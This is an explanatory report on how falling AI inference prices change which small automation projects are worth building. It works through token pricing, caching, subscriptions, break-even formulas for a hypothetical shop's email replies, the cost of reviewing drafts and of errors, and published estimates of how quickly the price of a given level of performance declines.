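# Cheap AI and small developers: which projects become worth doing when the cost of a task falls

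## What an AI task is and how it is paid for

A small developer is an individual, a freelancer, an open-source author or a firm of a few people that writes software or pays someone else to write it. Small developers have always had more ideas for programs than time or money to build them. A plumbing firm might want its job sheets turned into invoices automatically, and a choir treasurer might want a web page that shows who has paid. Programs like these mostly went unbuilt because a programmer's week cost more than the program would have saved.

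AI models now do a good part of a programmer's work for a fee, and the fee for a task of fixed difficulty has been falling several-fold a year. Which projects have become worth doing also depends on the cost of people's time. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, check that it does it, and repair it when it breaks, and those hours are not getting cheaper nearly as fast.

### Tokens, inference and coding agents

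This report covers large language models, which are programs that companies train on huge amounts of text and that return prose or code when a user sends a request. Training happens before a model goes on sale. Customers pay for inference, which means running the trained model to get an output.

Providers measure inference in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated a token at about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude models from version 4.7 onward split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, so the same page costs about 30% more on a new model if the price per token is unchanged.

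A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and repeats until a programming task is done. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The repetition makes agents expensive because a model keeps nothing from one step to the next. At every step, the agent sends the whole conversation again, plus whatever the last command returned. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, and most of the extra tokens were input.

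Cost per task is everything a developer pays the provider to finish one task, including long inputs and retries. Retries count because the provider bills a failed attempt like a successful one. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the developer keeps trying until one works, the average cost of a finished task is c/p, so a task that succeeds half the time costs twice as much as a single attempt. This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that attempts are independent, and a model that has failed once on a hard problem is likely to fail again. Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on problems that all eight models failed than on problems that all eight solved.

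The developer also cannot know the cost in advance. When a model ran the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. All the models underestimated their own token use when asked to forecast it, and the best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39.

### Writing a program once, or running a model on every item

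A developer can have a model write a program that then runs as ordinary software. The developer pays the model's fee once, as part of the build cost, which is the one-time cost of creating an automation, in hours and model fees. Alternatively, the developer can put the model inside the automation, so that every incoming email or invoice triggers a call to it. The fee for each call is part of the run cost, which is the cost of handling one item.

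*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares having a model write a program once with calling the model on every request. The task was to pick the right software function for a written request and fill in its parameters. Claude Opus 4.5 used 9,600 tokens to write the code, which then ran without the model and completed 96% of the 400 test cases. Calling the model on every request took about 550 tokens each time, judging by the ratios the paper reports. At that rate, the two methods break even at about 17 requests, and by the thousandth request the program had used a 57th as many tokens. These figures omit the hours someone spends specifying and checking the program, which will often cost a small developer more than the tokens.

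Some jobs can't be reduced to fixed code. Trooskens and colleagues also ran a test on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, with mixed layouts and badly scanned text. They used a model to extract the fields from each document and ordinary code for everything else. This got 80% of the key fields right, the same as when the model handled the whole job. *Agentic Compilation (2026)*, a paper on automating web browser tasks, notes that generated scripts have no model fee on later runs but still need an installed programming language, libraries and a configured machine.

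A fall in token prices matters more to a project that uses a model continually than to one that uses it once. If a model writes a program once for $2, a tenfold price cut saves $1.80, which probably doesn't affect whether the project is worth doing. But if a model reads 100,000 documents a month, the same cut can determine whether the project is worth doing.

### The metered bill

Under metered payment, programs send requests through an API (application programming interface) and the provider charges by the token. Providers quote prices per million tokens, and output costs more than input. Across Anthropic's current Claude models, it costs five times as much. Output includes the reasoning a model writes before it answers, as Google states on its price list, so even a short answer can be expensive.

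A sample task makes the arithmetic concrete. Anderson (2026), in *How much do AI coding agents cost per task, by model?*, uses a job in which the agent reads 200,000 tokens, around 150,000 words, and writes 30,000. Anderson is head of marketing at PointFive, which sells software for tracking AI spending, and he chose the figures as a plausible midpoint; he did not measure them. Assume prices of $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, which is what Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025:

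- reading: 200,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.60
- writing: 30,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.45
- total: $1.05

This treats every input token as new, and in an agent's loop most of them are repeats. Prompt caching deals with the repeats: the provider stores text it has already processed and charges much less when the same text arrives again. Suppose that 90% of the input is re-read from the cache at a tenth of the normal price. The agent then takes in 20,000 tokens of new material and re-reads each of them nine times on average:

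- new input: 20,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.06
- re-read input: 180,000 × $0.30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.054
- writing: $0.45
- total: about $0.56

To store text for five minutes, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price, which would add a cent and a half to the sample bill. The discount on re-reading stored text varies widely. Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price on most older models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, found that Composer, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, charged 40% of the input price, which would bring the sample bill to $0.73.

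The figures below give the cost of the same task at current prices. GPT-6 Luna is a low-priced model from OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work. Claude Opus 5.5 is the model Anthropic recommends in *Claude Fable 5.2* as a starting point for everyday coding.

| Model | Input / output / re-read price per million tokens | Sample task, no caching | Sample task, 90% re-read |
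|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed prices | $3 / $15 / $0.30 | $1.05 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.035 | $0.019 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $1.40 | $0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $2.80 | $1.40 |

With caching, the top model costs about 74 times as much as the cheap one. The table assumes every model uses the same number of tokens, but real models differ in how much they read and write. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A cheap model is also poor value if it fails three times and the developer then has to solve the problem.

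The 90% guess is, if anything, low. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) logged ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 752 task requests and 992.5 million tokens. Re-reads from the cache made up 94.8% of the tokens, and output made up less than 0.4%. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gives similar figures for the agent sessions behind that study, with 97.1% of input coming from the cache and 437 tokens read for every one written.

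The sample task is less realistic in its ratio of reading to writing. It has fewer than seven tokens read for each one written, against about 270 in the engineer's log. Pricing that log at the assumed rates, with $3.75 per million for storing text, gives about $518, or $0.69 a request. That is close to the sample bill, but the money goes to different things: writing accounts for 80% of the cached sample bill and only a tenth of the engineer's. Without caching the same tokens would have cost about $3,020. (Nobody paid exactly $518. The engineer used seven model versions at various prices, and the token count leaves out work that the agent handed to helper agents.)

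Because re-reading accounts for so much of the cost, a developer cannot always save money by trimming tokens. *The AI Era's Lines of Code? (2026)* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover what was removed. The number of tokens matters as much as their price, so a developer's bill can rise while prices fall. Pike's start-up noticed the problem when its coding agents were costing $10,000 a week.

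Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in bulk with no promise of an immediate answer, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts of 30% and 40% on some models for background requests to be completed within two and eight hours. Google has a free tier for small projects, on the condition that it may use the content to improve its products. List prices can also go up. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon on Google Cloud doubled from $2 and $10 to $4 and $20 on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended.

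### The flat subscription

The alternative is a fixed monthly fee that covers use up to a limit. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists Claude Pro at $20 when billed monthly and Claude Max at $100. ChatGPT Plus also costs $20 in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500. The Claude plans include Claude Code, and the ChatGPT plans include Codex.

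Anthropic limits how much subscribers can use in each five-hour period and each week, and describes the Max limits as five times Pro's. Max subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, while Pro subscribers must buy credits to use it. OpenAI also sells credits to subscribers who use up their allowance. It is hard to predict how many tasks an allowance will cover because, according to OpenAI, usage depends on the model, the amount of text it processes, the reasoning, the tools and the caching.

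Dividing a subscription's monthly fee by the metered cost of a task gives roughly the number of tasks a month above which the subscription is cheaper. At $0.72 for the sample task on Opus 5.5, a $20 plan breaks even at about 28 tasks a month, a little more than one per working day, provided the tasks fit within the plan's allowance. The engineer's ten weeks of work, $518 at metered rates, would have cost about $230 on a $100 plan, though it is unclear whether that much work would have fit. Within the allowance, an extra task adds nothing to the bill, so trying a doubtful idea takes only the developer's time.

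Subscriptions therefore suit build cost, when a person makes something with an agent. Run cost is usually billed by usage. A small firm that sells a product with a model inside it cannot serve its customers through the owner's ChatGPT Pro account, because OpenAI forbids subscribers to resell access. Anthropic partly combines the two ways of paying by giving Max subscribers $100 a month in API credits. That amount covers about 70 sample coding tasks at Fable's prices, and would cover a great many invoices at GPT-6 Luna's.

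## When a small automation pays for itself

A hypothetical shop answers 400 customer emails a month. Each reply takes an employee six minutes, or $2 of staff time at $20 an hour. The owner is considering an automation in which a model looks up the order, reads the returns policy and drafts a reply, which an employee reads before it goes out. The figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to invoices, booking requests or bug reports.

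### The rule

Each month the automation gains the shop

monthly gain = N × (V − m − r − e × L) − U

where, with the shop's figures:

- N is the number of items a month: 400 emails
- V is the value of the human time replaced on each item: $2
- m is the model cost of one item
- r is the review cost of one item: one minute, or $0.33
- e is the share of items that go out with an error in them, even after review: 2%
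- L is the average cost of such an error: $10 in refunds, apologies and lost custom
- U is upkeep: $40, or two hours a month of fixing whatever has broken

Missed errors therefore cost $0.20 per email on average. The project pays for itself if the total gain over the payback period covers the build cost, B. The shop's build cost is $400, or 20 hours of work, and the owner wants to recover it within a year.

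The last cost to include is the model. An agent that searches order histories and rereads them at every step could cost $1.22 per email, which is high. At that price, the gain is 400 × ($2 − $1.22 − $0.333 − $0.20) − $40, or about $59 a month, which recovers the build cost in just under seven months. If the same drafts cost $0.022 each, the gain is about $538 a month, which recovers the build cost in about three weeks. A further hundredfold fall in the model cost would add about $9 a month.

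| Monthly figures for 400 emails | Model at $1.22 | Model at $0.022 | Model at $0.00022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff time replaced | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Model | $488 | $8.80 | $0.09 |
| Review | $133 | $133 | $133 |
| Missed errors | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Upkeep | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Gain | $59 | $538 | $547 |

The drop from $1.22 to $0.022 is about 55-fold. According to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 55-fold drop takes about 21 to 30 months.

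The model accounts for two thirds of the running costs at the higher price and about 3% at $0.022. Once the price is that low, halving the minute of review would add $67 a month to the shop's gain, more than seven times what the last hundredfold price cut adds.

Anthropic's business customers seemed to give the fee little weight in 2025. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that tasks typical of computing jobs cost over 50% more than sales tasks but still dominated usage. This is weak evidence about small projects because the data cover only jobs that businesses had decided to automate, which excludes any project the fee had ruled out.

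V is the figure most likely to make the project look better than it is. Staff time is worth $20 an hour only if the shop has a good use for the hours it frees, about 33 a month here. If those hours are worth $10 each to the owner, V falls to $1, the review minute to $0.17, and the gain at the lower model price from $538 to about $205.

### Break-even volume

The break-even volume is the number of items a month at which the project only just repays its build cost in time. Over a payback period of T months the shop needs T × monthly gain to equal B. Solving for N gives

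break-even volume = (B ÷ T + U) ÷ (V − m − r − e × L)

The number of emails needed to break even each month is the fixed monthly cost divided by what each email contributes. For the shop, with a one-year payback, the fixed cost is $400 ÷ 12 + $40, or about $73 a month. At a cost of $1.22 per email, each email contributes about $0.25, so the shop needs about 297 emails a month. At $0.022, each contributes about $1.44, and the shop needs only about 51.

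A coding agent can also cut the build cost. If it reduces the building time from 20 hours to four, B falls to $80 and the break-even volume falls again, to about 32.

| Model cost per email | Break-even, $400 build | Break-even, $80 build |
|---|---|---|
| $1.22 | 297 emails a month | 189 |
| $0.022 | 51 | 32 |
| $0.00022 | 50 | 32 |

Even if the model and the build were free, the shop would need about 27 emails a month to cover the $40 of upkeep. An owner who gets only 20 emails a month is therefore right not to automate them, whatever the model costs.

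Cheaper inference changes the decision to automate mainly for low-volume users. Before counting the build cost, a shop with 100 emails a month would lose $15 a month at $1.22 per email but gain $104 at $0.022. A retailer with 10,000 emails gains more in dollars from the same price cut, as its monthly gain rises from about $2,400 to about $14,400, but it would have built the automation at either price. The price cut makes automation newly worthwhile for businesses with between 51 and 297 emails a month.

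Large users could also cut the fee by running a model themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares the two options for pulling data out of standard documents. Adapting a small model and renting a machine to run it cost $15,000 up front and $734 a month. At 100,000 documents a month, paying a provider per document cost $11,600 a year, about half the $23,800 for running the small model. The small model became cheaper only above about 439,000 documents a month, far more than most small developers will handle.

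Fixed costs of this kind kept many firms out of earlier forms of automation. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled the cost of adapting computer vision systems, which recognise things in images, to 420 tasks in the US economy. If each firm had to bear the development cost alone, only about 11% of the pay for those tasks was worth automating. The share rose sharply when one service spread the cost over every firm with the same task. A shop that rents a general-purpose model by the token benefits from the same kind of sharing. The provider bears most of the fixed cost, and the shop's remaining fixed cost is fitting the model to its own inbox.

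### What a correct answer costs

Price lists give the cost of an attempt, but the shop wants to know the cost of a good reply. In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) call this the cost-of-pass. It is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, the same c/p that gave the cost of a coding task with retries. If the model can never solve the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite and it makes sense to pay a person. Erol and colleagues therefore use the lower of the model's cost and a qualified human's cost for each problem.

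One study tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions. On two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave the cheapest correct answers. On AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students, a correct answer cost $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini available and $14.67 with the cheaper GPT-4o mini available instead. The weaker model failed so often that most of the $14.67 went to human experts.

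Cost-of-pass is calculated as if someone could tell for free whether each answer is right, and so when to stop trying. Erol and colleagues show how misleading this can be. They had Llama-3.1-8B pick options at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, against $8.07 for the best real entry. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so on average four nearly free guesses count as one correct answer, even though picking out the correct one would mean solving the problem. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out the cost of checking and the damage done by failures, and they explain how a user could add both.

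Cost-of-pass leaves out the staff time spent checking replies, which is a large omission for the shop. A model that costs $0.022 a try and drafts a good reply nine times in ten has a cost-of-pass of about $0.024. If a member of staff has to read every attempt, at $0.333 each, a good reply costs ($0.022 + $0.333) ÷ 0.9, or about $0.39, which is 16 times as much.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to the formula's other assumption, that attempts are independent. The formula's error depends on whether the failures fall on the same items each time. Imagine two models that each draft a good reply to 80% of emails. One has an 80% chance on every email, so after three attempts fewer than 1% of emails still lack a good reply. The other always succeeds on the same 80% and never on the rest, so 20% still lack one however many times it tries. *When Can LLM Reasoning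 Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general result that, with more retries, the failure rate falls toward, but never below, the share of items on which the model has no chance.

Most models will be somewhere between the two. As a rough correction, *UpSkill* (2026) treats k attempts whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ as about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four attempts count as 1.6. The objection matters a good deal for a shop owner who divides the cost of an attempt by a model's average score, but less for the figures from Erol and colleagues, who estimate the chance of success separately for each problem.

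Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, added checking and redoing to the sum. They work at OpenAI, and they collected 220 tasks from 44 occupations that took an experienced professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361. Assessing a model's version took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. If the expert tries the model once and does the job by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected cost is

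model fee + review cost + (1 − w) × cost of doing it by hand

where w is the chance that the model's work passes. Expert graders preferred the work of GPT-5 to the human's 39% of the time. Its fee was 474 times smaller than the expert's cost, or about $0.76. With review and redoing, the expected cost was $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, which made the expert working with GPT-5 only 1.18 times cheaper than the expert working alone. Asking GPT-5 for new versions until one passed raised that to 1.63 times. An expert who used the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have done better without it.

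If GPT-5 had been free, the work would still have been only 1.18 times cheaper, but halving the review time would have made it about 1.37 times cheaper. The test is strict, because it counts any result the graders did not prefer as a failure, and they most often judged GPT-5's losing work usable but weaker than the human's. Today's models are also much better. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each task, at a cost of $86, even a perfect model can't make a $361 task more than 4.2 times cheaper.

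### Putting a price on mistakes

The e × L in the rule follows the same reasoning as Zellinger and Thomson's method, which expresses every fault of a model in dollars. For each question, they add up the model's fee, the waiting time multiplied by a price of latency, a price of error if the answer is wrong, and a price of abstention if the model gives no answer. The price of error is what the user would pay to avoid one mistake. The best model for that user has the lowest average total.

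One study tested six models at June 2025 prices on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using 500 questions at each of three difficulty levels. Three were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. On the hardest questions, these made far fewer errors than the others but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. Ignoring waiting time, the reasoning models were still the better value once a mistake cost more than $0.20 (the figure in the paper's results; its abstract gives $0.01). At $20 an hour, five minutes spent redoing work costs $1.67, so nearly any job that a person would otherwise do is above that threshold. Pricing waiting time at up to $5 a minute raised the threshold to about $10.

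Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one when it is unsure. Sending everything straight to the large model was generally cheaper once a mistake cost more than $0.10. An exception was the cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the small model, which was unusually good at judging whether its own answers were right. For automating human work, they advise using the most powerful model available rather than trying to save on fees.

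The shop example shows where that advice stops applying. Suppose a stronger model would halve the missed errors, from 2% of emails to 1%, saving $0.10 an email. The shop should switch if the stronger model costs three times as much as its current $0.022 model, which adds $0.044 an email, but not if it costs ten times as much, which adds about $0.20. If prices then fall another hundredfold, the model that costs ten times as much adds only about a fifth of a cent an email, and switching to it is worth about $39 a month. That is more than the $9 a month the shop gains from the price cut by keeping its current model.

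The hard part is estimating L, the cost of an error. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit, which they put at about 1 in 1,500, to get $333 per error. This estimate includes the malpractice payout but not the harm to the patient. A shop owner who counts only refunds will also underestimate L, because some customers leave without complaining and never come back.

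An owner who has put a price on errors can also work out whether checking drafts is worthwhile. The shop's 2% of bad replies might come from a model that gets 10% of its drafts wrong and staff who catch four in five of those errors. Sending the drafts unread would save $0.33 per email on review but add $0.80 in errors, so the staff should read them. If the model got only 2% of drafts wrong, reading them would cost $0.33 per email and prevent $0.16 of errors, so the shop should send them unread. Checking is worthwhile when the model gets more than about 4% of its drafts wrong, or more than about 0.4% if each error costs $100.

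The example so far leaves out the cost of replacing the bad drafts that staff catch. If they have to start again on 8% of emails at $2 each, that adds $0.16 an email, or $64 a month. At $0.022 the shop would hardly notice the extra cost, but at $1.22 it wipes out the $59 gain.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who decides how much of a job to hand over to AI and how carefully to check the results. For a given amount of checking, the benefit is proportional to the share of work handed over, so it is best to hand over either all of it or none. A slight change in the AI's reliability or the worker's skill at spotting errors can therefore switch the best choice from doing the job by hand to handing it all over, or from careful checking to none. The paper also shows that an employee can have good reason to check less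 than the employer would like, since the employee does the checking and the employer bears much of the loss. Freelancers working alone have an advantage here because they do the checking and bear the loss themselves.

### Jobs that never pay

If r + e × L is larger than V, every item loses money and more volume increases the loss. The table gives the shop's break-even volume for different review times and error costs, assuming a model cost of $0.022, a build cost of $400 and errors in 2% of sent emails.

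| Review time per email | $10 per error | $25 per error | $50 per error | $100 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 51 | 64 | 114 | never |
| 3 minutes | 94 | 153 | never | never |
| 5 minutes | 659 | never | never | never |

Every "never" in the table would remain even if the model were free. The model's price matters only when the net saving per email is very small. With five minutes of review and $10 errors, for example, a free model would lower the break-even volume from 659 to 550.

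Replies to patients' messages come close to the bottom row. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024, as they sent 919 messages. GPT-4 drafted replies, which the clinicians could use or ignore. Clinicians who started from the draft and kept a reasonable part of it took a median of 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page, a difference well within chance. The drafts cut writing time from 88 seconds to 74, but the time before the clinician began to reply rose from 34 seconds to 53.

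If the shop's staff saved the same proportion of their six minutes, each email would save about $0.05 of their time, or $20 a month, which is half the upkeep. The Dutch comparison is imperfect because clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the replies that kept the draft's text were longer (54 words against 34), so patients may have got more for the same time. The model is also two generations out of date. But other studies have found similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a primary care trial of 10,679 replies, in which access to drafts increased reading time but didn't change reply time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and reports that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that time savings were inconsistent.

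Automation can save little time for a clinician who writes a 34-word answer in a minute and a half. The shop in the example saves time because a reply takes six minutes to write and one to check. An owner can test whether this holds by timing 20 emails each way before building anything.

The error rate is harder to test, because the errors that matter are those the reviewer misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had made up. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The exact figures won't carry over to a shop, because wrong suggestions were much more frequent than they would be in a usable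 product. But people reviewing a draft in a shop will probably also miss errors that they would not have made themselves.

Reviewers also leave some text unchecked. In a survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that they fully checked about 70% of their AI-drafted text. If the shop's staff read only 70% of drafts and still caught four in five errors in those, bad replies would rise from 2% to 4.4% of the total. Missed errors would then cost $0.44 per email. The shop would save $0.10 of review time per email but lose about $56 a month overall.

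Errors cost more the longer they go unnoticed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the delay before anyone learns whether the work was right as a multiplier on the cost of checking, because whoever approved the work is liable until then. A customer who gets a wrong reply will usually write back within days. But a bookkeeping automation that puts the wrong tax code on a supplier's invoices may repeat the mistake every month until the accounts are due, so L for that job is the cost of a year's corrections.

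Some items can also lose money even when the average item saves it. Suppose 50 of the shop's 400 emails are complaints, each complaint draft takes four minutes to check, and missed errors cost an average of $1 per complaint. Each complaint then loses the shop about $0.36, even though the total for review and errors is the same as before. If staff can recognise complaints at a glance and answer them by hand, the gain at $0.022 rises from $538 to about $556 a month. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in computer vision, where most of the savings available to individual firms came from automating part of a task, because the final gains in accuracy cost more than the labour they would have replaced.

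## How fast the price of a given task is falling

The shop's two model prices come from Benjamin Dichter's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published by CatalystNeuro in August 2026. A fixed level of AI performance cost $1.22 per task in February of that year and $0.022 in August. Other researchers have found falls of 13-fold, 71%, 40% and 7% a year over overlapping periods. Their estimates differ mostly because they held different things fixed.

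### Measuring price at fixed quality

A model that costs $2 per million tokens today is much better than one that cost $2 two years ago, so list prices alone understate how much cheaper AI has become. Researchers usually correct for this by tracking the price at fixed quality, which is the lowest price at a given date for reaching a given level of performance. They pick a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it, such as 75%. For each date, they find every model that reaches the score, calculate what each one costs to run on the test, and keep the lowest cost. The rate of decline is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of those costs over time.

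A price comparison has to use the cost of the whole test, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compares eight reasoning models on nine tasks. In 21.8% of the pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more in total, by up to 28 times, because it wrote much more hidden reasoning.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made an earlier estimate in 2025 using token prices. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score a model had to match. Epoch warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

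### The cheapest way to reach a score

Epoch has since switched to measuring the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and found that this cost had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and seven- to tenfold in games.

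The headline example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) is the price of answering questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. At the average rate of decline, 13-fold a year, the price would have dropped only to about $0.006, so it fell much faster than average in this example.

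Epoch's rate also depends on how long ago models first reached the score. The cost falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) at first and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

This slowdown matters to anyone deciding whether to build now or wait. Only those two figures are given, but if the rate declines steadily between them, a task that costs $1 when a model can first do it would cost about 2.7 cents after one year and 0.3 cents after two. Nearly all of the dollar saving would come in the first year.

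Gundlach and colleagues got their five- to tenfold rate from a shorter period, April 2024 to November 2025. They took token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and records their prices, always using the cheapest provider. They then multiplied those prices by the number of tokens each model had used on three tests: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs. Their regression was

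log(cost of running the test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 98% to 99% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 51%. The coefficient c gives the change in cost over time at a constant score. The main results exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who compares models would not choose it.

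The cost of a given task fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the three to a small developer's work, it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. When models that were poor value are also included, the three rates drop to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold a year.

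Gundlach and colleagues also split GPQA Diamond into bands by score, and found that the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom one. This fits Epoch's finding that the price of a level of performance falls fastest when models have only recently reached it. Waiting for prices to fall therefore saves less on a job that a weak model could already do in 2024 than on one that only the best models can do now.

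Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's 2025 estimate. They counted the extra tokens that newer models use, they left out the market's first years, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

Dichter's figures are for a broader test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Agent tasks make up 34% of the score, coding and scientific reasoning 24% each, and general ability the rest. He traced the cheapest model at each score and found the fall from $1.22 to $0.022. That is faster than his general estimate that a given level costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. A 56-fold fall every six months would come to more than 3,000-fold in a year, so the shop's owner shouldn't extrapolate from it. Dichter thinks the decline is speeding up, and estimates that a 100-fold fall takes about a year.

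Using the best model, however, has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each test rose three- to 18-fold a year. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the record costs ten times more. On GPQA Diamond, they associate roughly half of the measured progress with higher spending per question. Epoch AI has argued that the high cost of using a new capability may not last, because the price of reaching any given level falls quickly. Developers benefit from that fall only if they stay at the level they need instead of always moving up to the newest model.

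### List prices and price indices

List prices per token give much lower rates of decline. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by input price into an economy band under $0.50 per million tokens, a flagship band above $5 and a middle band between them. It then fits a curve to each band, using 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy band and every 1.55 years in the middle band, which is a 1.9-fold and a 1.6-fold fall per year. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so it shows no real trend. The other two fits are also weak, explaining 19% and 31%.

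The bands also hide most of the change that matters to a buyer. When a new economy model matches an old flagship, the price of that performance may have fallen a hundredfold, but neither band's curve shows the drop. Du illustrates the middle band with the fall from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. That is about 3.7-fold a year, more than twice the band's fitted rate, and GPT-4 was a flagship by Du's own cut-off.

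Economists measure price changes at constant quality with a hedonic index, a method they developed for computers that uses regression to estimate how price varies with quality. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built one from 21,024 posted prices, with a capability score for each model that combines results from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of the decline came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

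Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a faster decline, 71% a year, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most companies' models. Their index runs from February 2024 to October 2026 and gives more weight to the models that customers use most. Zhu's figures suggest that this weighting matters a great deal. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, the price at constant capability fell about sevenfold over the year with all models weighted equally, and about 22-fold with models weighted by tokens sold. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of text, so they probably move to cheaper models more readily than most buyers do.

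Both papers found that the price of a given model changes little after its release. Zhu found that prices fell 7% a year, and Zhang and colleagues found 14%. When Zhang and colleagues weighted their figure by usage, it became a rise of about 11% a year, because two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, had launched at promotional prices that their makers later raised. Prices at fixed quality fall because new models offer more for the same money.

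A developer therefore gets the saving only by switching models. If the shop's owner had built the email automation at $1.22 and never changed the model, a price fall of 7% to 14% over a year would raise the monthly gain from $59 to between $93 and $127. Moving after a year to a model that did the same work for a thirteenth of the price would raise it to about $509. Testing the replacement on a batch of old emails might take four hours, which would cost $80 at the shop's wage, and the switch would repay that within a week.

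The table sets the measurements side by side. The last column gives the time each rate would take to produce the shop's 55-fold fall.

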